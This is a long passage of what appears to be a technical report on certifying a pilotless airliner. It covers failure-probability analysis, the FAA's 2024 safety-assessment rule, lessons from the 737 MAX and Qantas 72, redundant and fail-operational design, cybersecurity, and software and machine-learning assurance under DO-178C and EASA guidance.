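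To analyse the function of keeping the aircraft at a safe speed, engineers list the ways it can go wrong, such as losing the airspeed reading or receiving a wrong one without a warning, and grade each on the severity scale. EASA tells applicants to include the harmful effects of a system's normal response to unusual outside conditions, as well as breakdowns. That gives an authority some grounds to ask about bad decisions by software that is working as designed, although nobody has a failure rate to enter in the analysis for such decisions.

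The grade sets the probability limit, and the engineers divide it among the possible causes. If ten unrelated combinations of faults could each cause the same catastrophic condition, the engineers might give each combination a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour.

Next, the engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram with the failure condition at the top and its possible causes branching out below. They add the probabilities of the faults if any one of them is enough to cause the condition, and multiply them if the faults must all happen together. If two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that at least one fails in a given hour is about 2 in 100,000, and the chance that both fail is 1 in 10 billion. A second analysis starts with each component's possible failures and traces their effects on the aircraft. EASA accepts that this is impractical for every part of a modern microchip,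 so engineers analyse functions instead and make cautious assumptions to compensate.

Multiplying is only valid if the faults are independent, and engineers look for reasons why they might not be in three common-cause analyses:

- Zonal analysis covers equipment installed close together, where a leak or a loose part from one system could damage another.
- Particular risk analysis covers events from outside the systems, such as fire, lightning, a bird strike or a burst tyre.
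- Common mode analysis covers mistakes repeated across supposedly separate units, in their specification, software, manufacture or maintenance.

It is easy to overlook maintenance errors when analysing failures. In 1983 mechanics left the oil seals off a part on all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011, and all three engines lost their oil on the same flight. The crew restarted one and landed in Miami.

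The FAA defines a single failure as any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent. If two computers could fail for the same reason, the loss of both therefore counts as a single failure, and no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic.

Finally, the engineers use ground rigs, simulators or flight tests to check the assumed effects of failures, and compare the finished design's failure rates with the budgeted rates.

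Some dangerous events fall outside this calculation. Paragraph 25.1309 exempts engine parts that break out of their casing, because other rules require designers to limit the damage they can do. Such debris disabled the hydraulics of United 232 and damaged much of Qantas 32, and both crews had to work out how to control their aircraft afterwards. An authority would have to ask separately for evidence of how an autonomous system would cope with this kind of damage.

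### What the 2024 rule changed

The FAA set the basic criteria for these assessments in 1970, when aircraft systems were much more separate from one another. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule that took effect in September 2024, rewrote them. Where the old text set limits for two classes of failure condition, the new rule separates hazardous conditions from major ones, as manufacturers already did in practice. It also makes the ban on catastrophic single failures explicit, applies the same general criteria to engine installations, and requires manufacturers to consider how a system failure could increase the loads on the aircraft's structure. The FAA expected the changes to cost manufacturers little because EASA already required most of them.

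The main new requirement concerns latent failures, which nobody detects when they happen. For example, a backup pump can seize and go unnoticed for weeks because the main pump still works. The FAA acknowledged that its earlier rules allowed it to certify an aircraft in which a latent failure plus one more failure could cause a catastrophe.

Manufacturers must now eliminate, as far as practical, any latent failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Where elimination is impractical, they must minimize the time the failure can go unnoticed. The requirement does not apply if the system would meet its probability limits even with the latent failure present.

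Stricter conditions apply where two failures together could cause a catastrophe and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding another safeguard is impractical. The chance that the hidden failure is present must not exceed one in 1,000, and once it is present, the remaining chance of catastrophe must be remote, meaning no more than about one in 100,000 per hour. Together these limits give one in 100 million per hour, ten times the overall limit, so at least one of the two figures must be below its limit.

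The FAA had proposed applying the one-in-1,000 figure much more widely. Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, objected that the figure would apply no matter how many other failures had to happen first. The agency then moved the figure into its guidance as one acceptable method.

These provisions would matter more on a pilotless airliner because an automatic function that replaces a pilot's emergency actions would go unused on nearly every flight. If it failed, nobody would find out until the emergency, unless the aircraft tested it.

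Other parts of the 2024 rule assume a flight crew. The rule requires systems to give the crew timely information about unsafe conditions. Its new text on flight controls requires probable malfunctions to be "readily counteracted by the pilot", and requires an alert to the crew when the controls switch to a mode that handles differently. An applicant could not meet these requirements as written for an aircraft without a crew.

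### Credit for the crew

A manufacturer may count on the crew to deal with a failure, but the FAA expects the manufacturer to verify that the system gives the warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time. Pilots and human-factors specialists review this, and in complex cases the manufacturer may have to confirm the crew's response in a simulator. If the action passes the review, the analysis treats it as done.

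The EASA guidance calls this "full credit". Neither authority considers it feasible to put a probability on crew error, so the fault tree in effect contains a pilot who never fails at any task that passed the review. (Mechanics get the same credit for reasonable maintenance tasks, and would keep it on a pilotless aircraft.)

A fault can also get a higher severity rating when the analysis cannot count on a crew to respond. The table shows a fault that a crew can handle with significant extra work but that destroys the aircraft if nobody handles it.

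| | Two pilots aboard | No pilot and no automatic replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Major | Catastrophic |
| Allowed probability per flight hour | About 10⁻⁵ | About 10⁻⁹ |
| May a single failure cause it? | Yes | No |
| Usual development assurance level | C | A |

An applicant adapting an existing airliner's safety assessment for flight without a crew would have to reassess every classification that depends on a crew action, including those of systems unrelated to the new automation, such as cabin pressure or fuel transfer. Alerts need reassessing too. EASA already requires manufacturers to assess a system's failure together with the failure of its alert, and to look for a single fault that could cause both. Without a crew, the alert becomes an input to software, which would act on a doubtful warning unless its designers had programmed it to hold back.

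The FAA limits the credit given for crew action. It says crew action should not substitute for adequate system design, and its 2024 circular tells manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. The Boeing 737 MAX is a large part of the reason for that second instruction.

### The 737 MAX

The engines on the 737 MAX were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. It moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the measured angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too large. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

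Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major. It assumed pilots would notice within seconds, pull the nose back up, readjust the tail with the trim switches on the control wheel and, if the problem persisted, cut power to the motor that moved the tail. The ban on single failures applied only to catastrophic failure conditions, so Boeing could rely on one sensor.

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa and killed 157. The Ethiopian pilots cut power to the trim motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel. When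 they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the tail movement without the other effects of a faulty sensor. In the accidents, the false reading also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The sensor fault thus created the emergency and, by setting off so many alarms, made the pilots less able to deal with it. In fault-tree terms, Boeing had wrongly treated the crew as a safeguard independent of the sensor.

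The night before the Lion Air crash, a third crew flew the same aircraft with the same bad sensor. They cut power to the motor and landed safely, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Three flights are far too few to give a success rate, but full credit assumes that crews always succeed, and only one of these three did.

Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to switch off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can no longer move the tail further than pilots can counter with the control column. The FAA allowed the aircraft back into service in November 2020. This fix still depends on pilots, who fly without MCAS when it switches off. A pilotless aircraft could use the same fix only for functions it could do without for the rest of the flight.

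In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which instructed the FAA to have manufacturers document failure modes and pilots' response times to them more clearly. The act also requires manufacturers to disclose the design, purpose and failure modes of any system that changes the flight path or airspeed, or operates a critical control function, without a command from the crew. On a pilotless airliner, this would include nearly all of the flight control system.

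Manufacturers must also report later changes. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but an international panel of aviation authorities found that the company had not updated some certification documents to match. The Act requires the FAA to set milestones at which it checks whether a change has made a system novel. The FAA is still writing permanent disclosure rules, and its March 2026 notice applies until they are finished. Under the notice, a change is material if it could undermine a certification assumption, including one about human factors.

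How often pilots make mistakes remains an open question. An industry working group submitted the General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) to the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities. The official position is still that nobody can usefully calculate a probability of crew error.

### One fault, without the credit

Suppose an airliner loses reliable airspeed readings once in 100,000 flight hours (an invented rate), perhaps because ice has blocked its probes. The fault is harmless if something holds a sensible pitch and engine thrust until the readings return, but catastrophic otherwise.

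With pilots aboard, the analysis can credit them with doing this. Without them, an automatic function has to, and its allowed failure probability *p* follows from the limit for catastrophic conditions:

10⁻⁵ × *p* ≤ 10⁻⁹, so *p* ≤ 10⁻⁴

The function may fail in at most one in 10,000 such faults. A fleet that flies 60 million hours would experience the fault about 600 times, with an expected 0.06 accidents.

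Software that handles blocked probes must therefore meet a far stricter standard than crews have demonstrated, as the loss of Air France 447 shows. An applicant could reasonably object that nobody ever required pilots to prove that they meet it. The objection is fair for this one fault but weaker for the aircraft as a whole, because a pilot who sometimes mishandles blocked probes can also respond to faults missing from the fault tree, whereas the software function cannot. The stricter standard partly makes up for losing that protection, but no one has calculated whether it makes up for enough.

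The result also depends entirely on the function failing independently of the airspeed readings, not for the same reason. The next table keeps the fault rate and the function's one-in-10,000 chance of failure but assumes that the two failures can share a cause.

| Arrangement | Catastrophes per flight hour | Compared with the limit | Expected accidents in 60 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared | 10⁻⁹ | At the limit | 0.06 |
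| One fault in 100 comes from a sensor that the function also needs | About 10⁻⁷ | 100 times too high | 6 |
| One fault in ten comes from a software flaw that also disables the function | About 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 times too high | 60 |

Improving the function does not help in the last two cases. Even if the function never failed on its own, the shared sensor would cause a catastrophe once in ten million hours. The design would also break the ban on single failures, so an applicant could not justify it by showing that the sensor was very reliable. A shared cause would use up the whole limit if it accounted for just one in 10,000 of the faults.

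The function can also break before anyone needs it. If it fails silently once in 100,000 hours, the chance that it is already broken reaches one in 10,000 after ten hours without a check. The FAA's circular uses the same two figures in an example, where the latent failure may have a probability of at most 10⁻⁴ if the active failure has a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. In practice the aircraft would have to test the function automatically before every flight, or almost every flight. These tests would find broken hardware but not design mistakes, because a function with flawed logic would pass every time.

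The applicant needs a separate limit on the probability that the function acts when nothing is wrong. MCAS was also an automatic safeguard, and it caused two accidents by responding to a danger that did not exist.

### Designs that keep flying

An autopilot with two channels can compare their outputs and disconnect if they disagree, which is safe as long as a pilot takes over. Engineers call such a system fail-passive. A pilotless aircraft would need its flight control to be fail-operational, or able to keep working after a failure, from the start of the take-off run until the aircraft stops. Today's automatic landing systems meet that standard for the last part of an approach in very low visibility.

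#### Redundancy and voting

A system with three channels can outvote one that disagrees with the other two. After it shuts that channel down, it cannot determine which of the remaining two is right if they disagree.

Suppose a system needs two working channels, and each channel fails independently once in 10,000 hours on average. On a ten-hour flight, each channel has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing. A system with three channels would be left with fewer than two on about 3 flights in a million, or 3 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, which is 300 times the limit of 10⁻⁹. A system with four channels would be left with fewer than two on about 4 flights in a billion, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is within the limit.

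A flaw shared by all the channels would invalidate this calculation. Even if such a flaw appeared only once in ten million hours, the four-channel system would fail about 100 times more often than the limit allows, and adding a fifth or sixth identical channel would not help.

On 7 October 2008 Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air data units began to send brief bursts of wrong values, including an angle of attack of about 50 degrees. The flight control computers compared the three sources, and when one jumped away from the others they ignored it and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if a second jump arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted it. When this happened, the computers responded as if the aircraft were close to stalling and pushed the nose down. They did it again a few minutes later. At least 110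 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were hurt, many of them by hitting the ceiling. The pilots diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed by hand.

The aircraft had redundant sensors and computers, and the other two air data units were working. But the computers used the same logic for handling bad data, and its designers had not anticipated two jumps with that spacing. Airbus later changed the logic.

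The Australian investigators judged the effect hazardous rather than catastrophic. This was the only known case in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340, so the flaw was within the limit of one in ten million per hour for a hazardous condition. On a pilotless aircraft the same event might well have been catastrophic. The autopilot had disconnected, warnings of a stall and of excessive speed kept sounding, and without pilots something else would have had to decide which data to trust and then land the aircraft. One event in 28 million hours is about 36 times the limit for a catastrophic condition.

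#### Dissimilar designs

The usual defence against shared flaws is to build the channels differently. Since the A320 in the 1980s, Airbus has used two types of flight control computer with different processors and separately written software. Designers can do the same with sensors. For example, an aircraft can estimate its airspeed from its angle of attack, weight and measured accelerations, without the probes that ice can block.

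Programs written by separate teams do not necessarily fail independently. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written independently from one specification and ran each on a million test inputs. Individual programs rarely failed, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than expected by chance, partly because some cases were hard for everyone. Dissimilar software is still better than identical copies, but an authority could not accept a fault tree that multiplied two programs' failure rates as if they were independent.

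#### A last mode that can land

Airliners with electronic controls have simpler modes for when data or computers fail. On an Airbus, the computers switch off their automatic protections in stages until the pilot's stick moves the control surfaces almost directly. The older 737 design still has cables that let pilots fly by hand if hydraulic power fails. Each of these fallbacks leaves more of the work to the pilots, who are the last backup.

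A pilotless aircraft has nobody aboard to work mechanical backup controls, so its last backup would have to be automatic. A supervisor on the ground could not fly it by hand, because a satellite link adds too much delay and the failure might have cut the link. This backup would need its own computers, power supply and sensors, and software simple enough for engineers to check very thoroughly. It could fly less well than the main system, making only gentle turns and using only a few long runways, but it would have to slow the aircraft, lower the landing gear, land and stop.

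The backup might also have to work for hours, since over an ocean the nearest runway can be three hours away. If the main system fails once in a million hours and the backup fails once in 10,000 hours of use, the chance of losing the backup on a three-hour diversion is 3 in 10,000. The chance of losing both is then 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, nearly a third of the limit for that condition. These figures are plausible, but they again assume that whatever disables the main system doesn't affect the backup.

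Deciding when to switch to the backup is difficult. Switching because of a single faulty monitor would turn a harmless fault into an emergency, but waiting for several monitors to agree could take too long near the ground. Assuring the monitors is part of software assurance.

### Protection against electronic attack

The probability limits do not cover deliberate attacks. FAA guidance excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts from the outside events that a safety assessment must consider. During the 2024 rulemaking, Boeing asked the FAA to address collisions in its definition of outside events, and the FAA replied that the definition already excluded deliberate ones. The exclusion is sound because a failure rate describes chance events. An attacker chooses the moment, may try again after a failed attempt, and can target the main system and its backup together, on many aircraft at once.

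Authorities therefore regulate electronic attack separately. Since 2021 Europe's CS 25.1319 has required manufacturers to protect an aircraft's systems and networks from "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" that could affect safety. Manufacturers must identify and assess the security risks, reduce them where necessary, and give airlines instructions for maintaining the protections. The FAA had imposed similar requirements through special conditions for years, and in August 2024 it proposed to make them a general rule. Its circular on safety assessments lists three industry standards, DO-326 on the overall process, DO-356 on methods, and DO-355 on security once the aircraft is in service.

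Security engineers identify the ways into the aircraft's systems, such as satellite links, maintenance laptops, software updates and the passengers' wireless network. They work out what an intruder could do from each, and grade the harm on the severity scale used for failures. Because they cannot calculate the probability of an attack, they judge how difficult it would be and add barriers until it is difficult enough given the harm it could do. They then test the barriers by trying to break in.

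Pilots are one of today's barriers against cyberattacks. If the aircraft behaves strangely, they can disconnect the autopilot, switch off equipment, navigate by radio beacons or by looking outside, and tell a controller. On aircraft with electronic flight controls, these actions would help less against an intruder who had reached the flight computers, but the crew can still deal with many lesser attacks, such as a corrupted route. Without a crew, those attacks are classed as more severe, as faults are, and need stronger barriers.

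Letting a supervisor on the ground override the aircraft would restore some of the protection a pilot provides, but it would also create a new route for attack. Anyone who can take control from the ground in an emergency, including an employee, can also do so maliciously. A deliberate crash like the Germanwings co-pilot's might involve ten aircraft if carried out from a control room. Encryption and digital signatures can show that a command came from the right place, but not that the sender meant well.

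One remedy is to restrict what the ground may command. The aircraft could accept a choice of runway from a list it had checked against its own fuel, weight and terrain data, and refuse direct commands to its controls. Some decisions could require two people. However, a supervisor who correctly spotted a problem that the permitted commands did not cover could do nothing about it, even though such problems are the reason for having a supervisor.

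Software updates need similar care, because an attacker who got into the update system could reach the whole fleet. Releasing updates to a few aircraft first would limit the damage from both malicious changes and accidental errors, but the other aircraft would keep the old flaw for longer.

The last-resort landing mode would be safest if it accepted no outside data during flight, so that an intruder in the main system could not alter it. Something would still have to activate it when an intruder had taken over the main system but the system appeared healthy, most obviously a signal from the ground. An attacker who learned to send that signal could force an aircraft to land early, which is much less harmful than taking over its controls. However, an attacker who sent it to every aircraft in a region at once could divert more of them than the nearby airports could handle.

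## Assuring the software, including parts learned from data

The voting logic, run-time monitors and last-resort landing mode would all be software. Much of it would need development assurance level A, the strictest, because an error could destroy the aircraft. Engineers know how to reach level A with hand-written code, but no authority appears to have accepted a way to reach it with software that learns its behaviour from training data. An applicant would probably need such software to find a runway in a camera image or to understand a controller's speech.

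### How engineers assure level A code

The standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. DO-178C lists objectives that the developer must meet and document (71 at level A, 69 at level B, 62 at level C and 26 at level D), but it sets no limit on the number of errors. For 30 of the level A objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking.

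The developer starts from what the aircraft needs the software to do and refines those requirements until a programmer can write code directly from them. Engineers keep records that trace every requirement to code and every piece of code back to a requirement. Reviewers check each stage against the one before it. Testers base the tests and their expected results on the requirements, not the code, and include both normal and abnormal inputs.

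The developer then measures structural coverage, meaning how much of the code those tests exercised. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), meaning the tests must show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome.

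Suppose a requirement tells the system to abandon the approach if the aircraft is below 1,000 feet and either its speed or its descent rate is outside the limits for landing. That decision has three conditions, and so eight possible combinations. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Below 1,000 feet | Speed outside limits | Descent rate outside limits | Abandon approach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
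| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 2 and 4 differ only in height, tests 1 and 3 only in speed, and tests 3 and 4 only in descent rate, and the outcome changes within each pair. The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations but can need as few as 11 tests.

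Suppose the programmer leaves out a pair of brackets, so that an excessive descent rate triggers the manoeuvre at any height. An airliner coming down from cruise normally descends faster than the landing limit, so this aircraft would keep breaking off its descent. Tests 1 and 3 would satisfy level B and miss the mistake, but test 2 exposes it. MC/DC can still miss the mistake, though. If test 2 had used a wrong speed instead of an excessive descent rate, the four tests would still achieve full coverage, and the faulty code would pass them all.

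None of this would reveal that the requirement should have mentioned a truck on the runway. Structural coverage can reveal code that no requirement explains, because no test will have run it, but it cannot reveal a missing requirement. Engineers do check requirements for completeness, using reviews and simulation under ARP4754B, but they have no comparable way to measure it. The best-known software-related accidents and upsets in airliners came from faults in the requirements. MCAS on the 737 MAX did what Boeing had specified, and the flaw in the computers on Qantas Flight 72 was in the designers' rule for handling bad data. A pilotless aircraft would have no crew to make up for a missing requirement.

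### Where a trained network breaks the method

A neural network is a long calculation. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the results and passes on the sum, often replacing it with zero if it is negative. Engineers choose the layout, and a training program then adjusts the weights until the outputs match a large set of examples. The code that runs the finished network may be only a few hundred lines of multiplication and addition, and DO-178C works well for those lines. But the network's behaviour depends on the weights, and there may be millions of them.

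In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, describe the problems a developer meets in following the usual process. Nobody can specify what a runway looks like pixel by pixel, so training examples take the place of detailed requirements. No single weight has a meaning that an engineer could trace to a requirement, and reading all the weights would not help a reviewer understand the network. Structural coverage becomes useless because every input passes through practically the whole network, so a single test can give 100% coverage even if the input is a photograph of a car park.

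A network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, and usually gives consistent outputs for similar inputs. Its output is hard to predict for images that nobody has tried. The FAA accepts on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that assurance of such systems cannot rely on traditional methods.

An applicant could do without learned components in much of the aircraft, because conventional code can already hold a course, follow a radio beam and land in fog. Learned components are hard to avoid where the input is an image or speech, and perhaps where the system must assess a situation that no one foresaw.

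### Learning assurance, from the domain to the aircraft's computer

EASA's approach is learning assurance, a set of planned activities meant to find and correct errors in the learning process and to show that the trained model also works on inputs it was not trained on. The agency described it in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in 2024. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements descending on the left and tests rising on the right. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and training, making a W.

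One example is a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image so that an airliner can land when satellite signals are jammed.

#### Defining the domain

The applicant starts from the operational domain of the whole aircraft and derives a more detailed one for the network. The network's domain covers factors that affect the camera image, such as distance from the runway, angle of approach, visibility, position of the sun, snow, runway lighting and dirt on the lens. Ten such parameters, each divided into five ranges, give 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million.

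A study from the German aerospace centre DLR, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), notes that EASA gives developers only limited guidance on deriving the network's operating domain from the aircraft's. This step deserves more attention, because omitting a condition here is equivalent to missing a requirement in conventional software. For example, if developers don't list wet runways at night as a condition, they won't collect pictures of them.

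#### Managing the data

Next, the applicant collects images, labels the runway in each and splits them into separate sets for training, tuning and final testing. EASA expects evidence that the data are accurate, correctly labelled, complete and representative, and that engineers can trace how each version of the network came from the data.

A data set can be representative without being complete. A representative set contains conditions in the proportions in which aircraft meet them. If one landing in 5,000 involves a snow-covered runway at dusk, a representative set of 100,000 landings contains 20 such landings. A network that failed on all 20 would lose only 0.02 percentage points of overall accuracy, too little to notice in the average. A complete set therefore needs a much larger share of these landings than occurs in service, and the applicant has to correct for the difference when estimating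 how often the network will fail.

The test images must also be independent of the training images. A network trained on pictures of Frankfurt may recognise the airport's terminal buildings, so a test there would overstate its performance at other airports. Testing at airports absent from the training data is a better check.

#### Training

EASA's framework separates training, which takes place on the ground, from the use of the network in flight, where the weights stay fixed. An applicant that claims the training process itself as evidence of safety must qualify the training tools, but EASA prefers evidence about the finished network. This preference seems sensible, since training the same network twice from different random starting weights gives two different sets of weights.

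#### Verifying the model

An applicant then has to show generalisation, meaning that the network performs on new inputs from its domain about as well as it did on the examples. EASA's guidance requires a quantified limit on the difference. One standard limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a result in probability theory. If the network gets a fraction *Ê* of *n* independent test images wrong, then with confidence 1 − δ its true error rate *E* satisfies

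*E* ≤ *Ê* + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

With 100,000 test images and 99.9% confidence, the second term is √(6.9 / 200,000), or about 0.006. A network that got 0.1% of the test images wrong could therefore have a true error rate of up to 0.7%.

Even that result depends on the images being independent, and frames from a video are not. A camera that takes 25 frames a second through the last minute of an approach produces 1,500 nearly identical pictures, so 100,000 frames may come from only 67 landings. If each landing counts as one sample, the second term grows to about 0.23. The true error rate could then be as high as 23%, and a bound that loose is useless as evidence.

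Other formulas give a limit on the error based on the size of the network and the amount of training data, without a separate test set. For large networks, this limit is often above 100%, so it gives no information about the error. EASA commissioned a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to look for practical methods. EASA says the project covered generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, MLEAP also assessed whether the available verification tools were feasible to use.

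Robustness means that small disturbances do not change the software's output much. Testers can add glare, sensor noise or a smear on the lens and count the failures, but they cannot try every variation. If each of a million pixels can shift by up to two brightness levels up or down, one photograph has 5 to the power of a million possible versions.

#### Verifying the implementation

Engineers often have to shrink a trained network, for example by rounding its weights, because the computer in an aircraft is much smaller than the one used for training. If the network reports a runway when its score exceeds 0.500, the original may score a hazy image at 0.503 and the rounded version at 0.498, so the aircraft's version misses a runway that the tested one found. The applicant must show that this conversion has not degraded the network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, engineers cannot check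 this on the software alone and have to do it after integrating the network into the wider system. DO-178C then applies to the code that runs the network, as to any other code.

EASA also wants the aircraft to record data about the network's behaviour, and wants engineers and users to be able to get an adequate explanation of its outputs. The recordings would matter more on a pilotless flight than they do today, because investigators could not interview a crew and nobody on board would have noticed a strange output that did no harm.

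### What the authorities accept so far

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept learned components only below levels A and B, and only if developers train them on labelled examples before they enter service. An applicant also cannot claim a lower level just because the learned component is a small part of a larger system. This limits learned components to uses where their failure would be, at worst, "major" on the severity scale. On a pilotless airliner, misjudging the runway's position would usually be catastrophic.

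The approvals so far fit within the cap. In the United States, Collins used a small neural network to replace a heavy calculation in a function that suggests the best cruising altitude to the pilot. The function was deliberately at level D so that Collins and the FAA could concentrate on the evidence. Collins gave the FAA a paper on the network's design, domain, training data and test results. The two then agreed a method of compliance in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle a new question on one project. In Europe, Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected runway overrun warnings to come first and traffic detection next. EASA's approval of Embraer's overrun warning system in July 2026 confirmed the first part of that forecast.

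| Document | What it covers | Limit on safety role | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | AI that assists or works with people | No level A or B | In use on projects through special conditions |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | The same, as proposed rules | Criticality initially capped | Comments closed in March 2026; no final rules |
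| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 | Scrutiny rises with criticality | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| FAA roadmap, Version I (2024) | Principles, with details settled project by project | Start with low-criticality functions | No newer version apparent |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Development of machine-learning components | Levels C and D only | Due in mid-2026; does not appear to have come out |

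#### Europe

Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 is EASA's first formal draft of rules on artificial intelligence. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes it as one stage of a two-stage proposal. The NPA covers supervised learning, in which people label the examples, and unsupervised learning, in which software looks for patterns in unlabelled data. EASA told Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that it does not allow certified systems to keep learning in service. Engineers must retrain them on the ground and introduce each update as a controlled change.

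The draft is generic, and EASA's plan for the rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, leaves the changes to airworthiness, airline and drone rules to later subtasks. EASA promised that a second NPA, in 2026, would start on those changes, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. It had not been published when Ryan (2026) reported from the agency's September conference in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and it does not appear to have been published since. Until it is, the draft has no link to the rules under which EASA certifies airliners.

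Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects to approve no Level 2 system before 2035, and to approve systems that a human cannot override only in 2050. These dates look like a poor guide. The technology has moved much faster than most people expected, and the obstacle is the methods of assurance, whose progress depends on how much work authorities and manufacturers put into them.

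The European Cockpit Association also told Halldale that people should remain the only decision-makers, that systems whose processing nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical use, and that AI should be certified to the same standards as everything else. A trained network cannot meet DO-178C as written at any of the upper levels, so the last demand, taken literally, would rule out its use there. If the association means the same level of safety by another method, EASA agrees with it. The objection to opaque systems is stronger. Engineers can usually find the faulty line in conventional software and show that they have fixed it, whereas retraining a network may fix one error and introduce another somewhere else.

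#### The link to the AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. Most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it adopts rules on AI safety components in airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 partly in response.

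Article 14 is the requirement that causes trouble for a pilotless airliner, because it says people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The Commission only has to "take into account" this requirement, so it could decide that a supervisor on the ground is enough, or accept another arrangement that achieves the same purpose.

#### With no human present

EASA's Proposed Issue 03 begins to address oversight of Level 3 systems. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on its opening chapters, describes two forms. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, a separate, independent system imitates an attentive human. EASA intends both forms to satisfy Article 14. An airliner with no human supervisor would depend on delegated oversight.

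Delegated oversight seems unlikely to work for the decisions that matter most. A simple overseer can check fuel, terrain and speed limits, but deciding whether a burning smell justifies landing on a short runway takes something close to a captain's judgement. An overseer that could do that would probably be a learned system too, with the same gap in its assurance. If it were trained on the same data, it might also make the same mistakes.

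According to the same post, EASA proposes letting an internal board lower the required assurance level by one step for AI that demonstrably makes flying safer. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, so it would exclude the software for which an autonomous airliner most needs it.

The paper also covers only systems built for specific jobs and treats artificial general intelligence as impossible to certify at present. It does allow large language models, with strict limits on how critical their function may be. Applicants face a trade-off, because general models are the most likely to cope with an emergency that nobody anticipated but are too broad for anyone to define a tight operational domain for them. A narrow network is easier to assure but less useful in such an emergency.

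#### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) contains principles but no detailed requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise its approach as working within existing processes, starting with minor functions, and approving systems with fixed weights before any that keep learning. More technical work has followed, including *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government report on verification methods for applications including autonomous flight control and collision avoidance. Because the report is research, an applicant cannot expect approval just by following it.

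DO-178C works worldwide because an international committee wrote it and both authorities accept it. SAE and EUROCAE set up a committee in 2019 to write a similar standard for machine learning. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target date for publishing the standard. The committee, which includes the authorities, could not agree on any guidance for levels A and B in the first version. EUROCAE planned a separate study for June 2027 on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error in a simulator.

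The FAA has a more basic reservation. It thinks the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished network. It has told industry to define requirements for measurable properties, such as expected error, sensitivity to small input changes, and how fully the data cover the domain, and then to show that the installed system meets them. For a network, the FAA's approach looks like the better starting point. A careful process is persuasive for conventional code partly because each step produces something a reviewer can read and check, whereas training produces a file of numbers that a reviewer can't check by reading.

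### Proving things about a network

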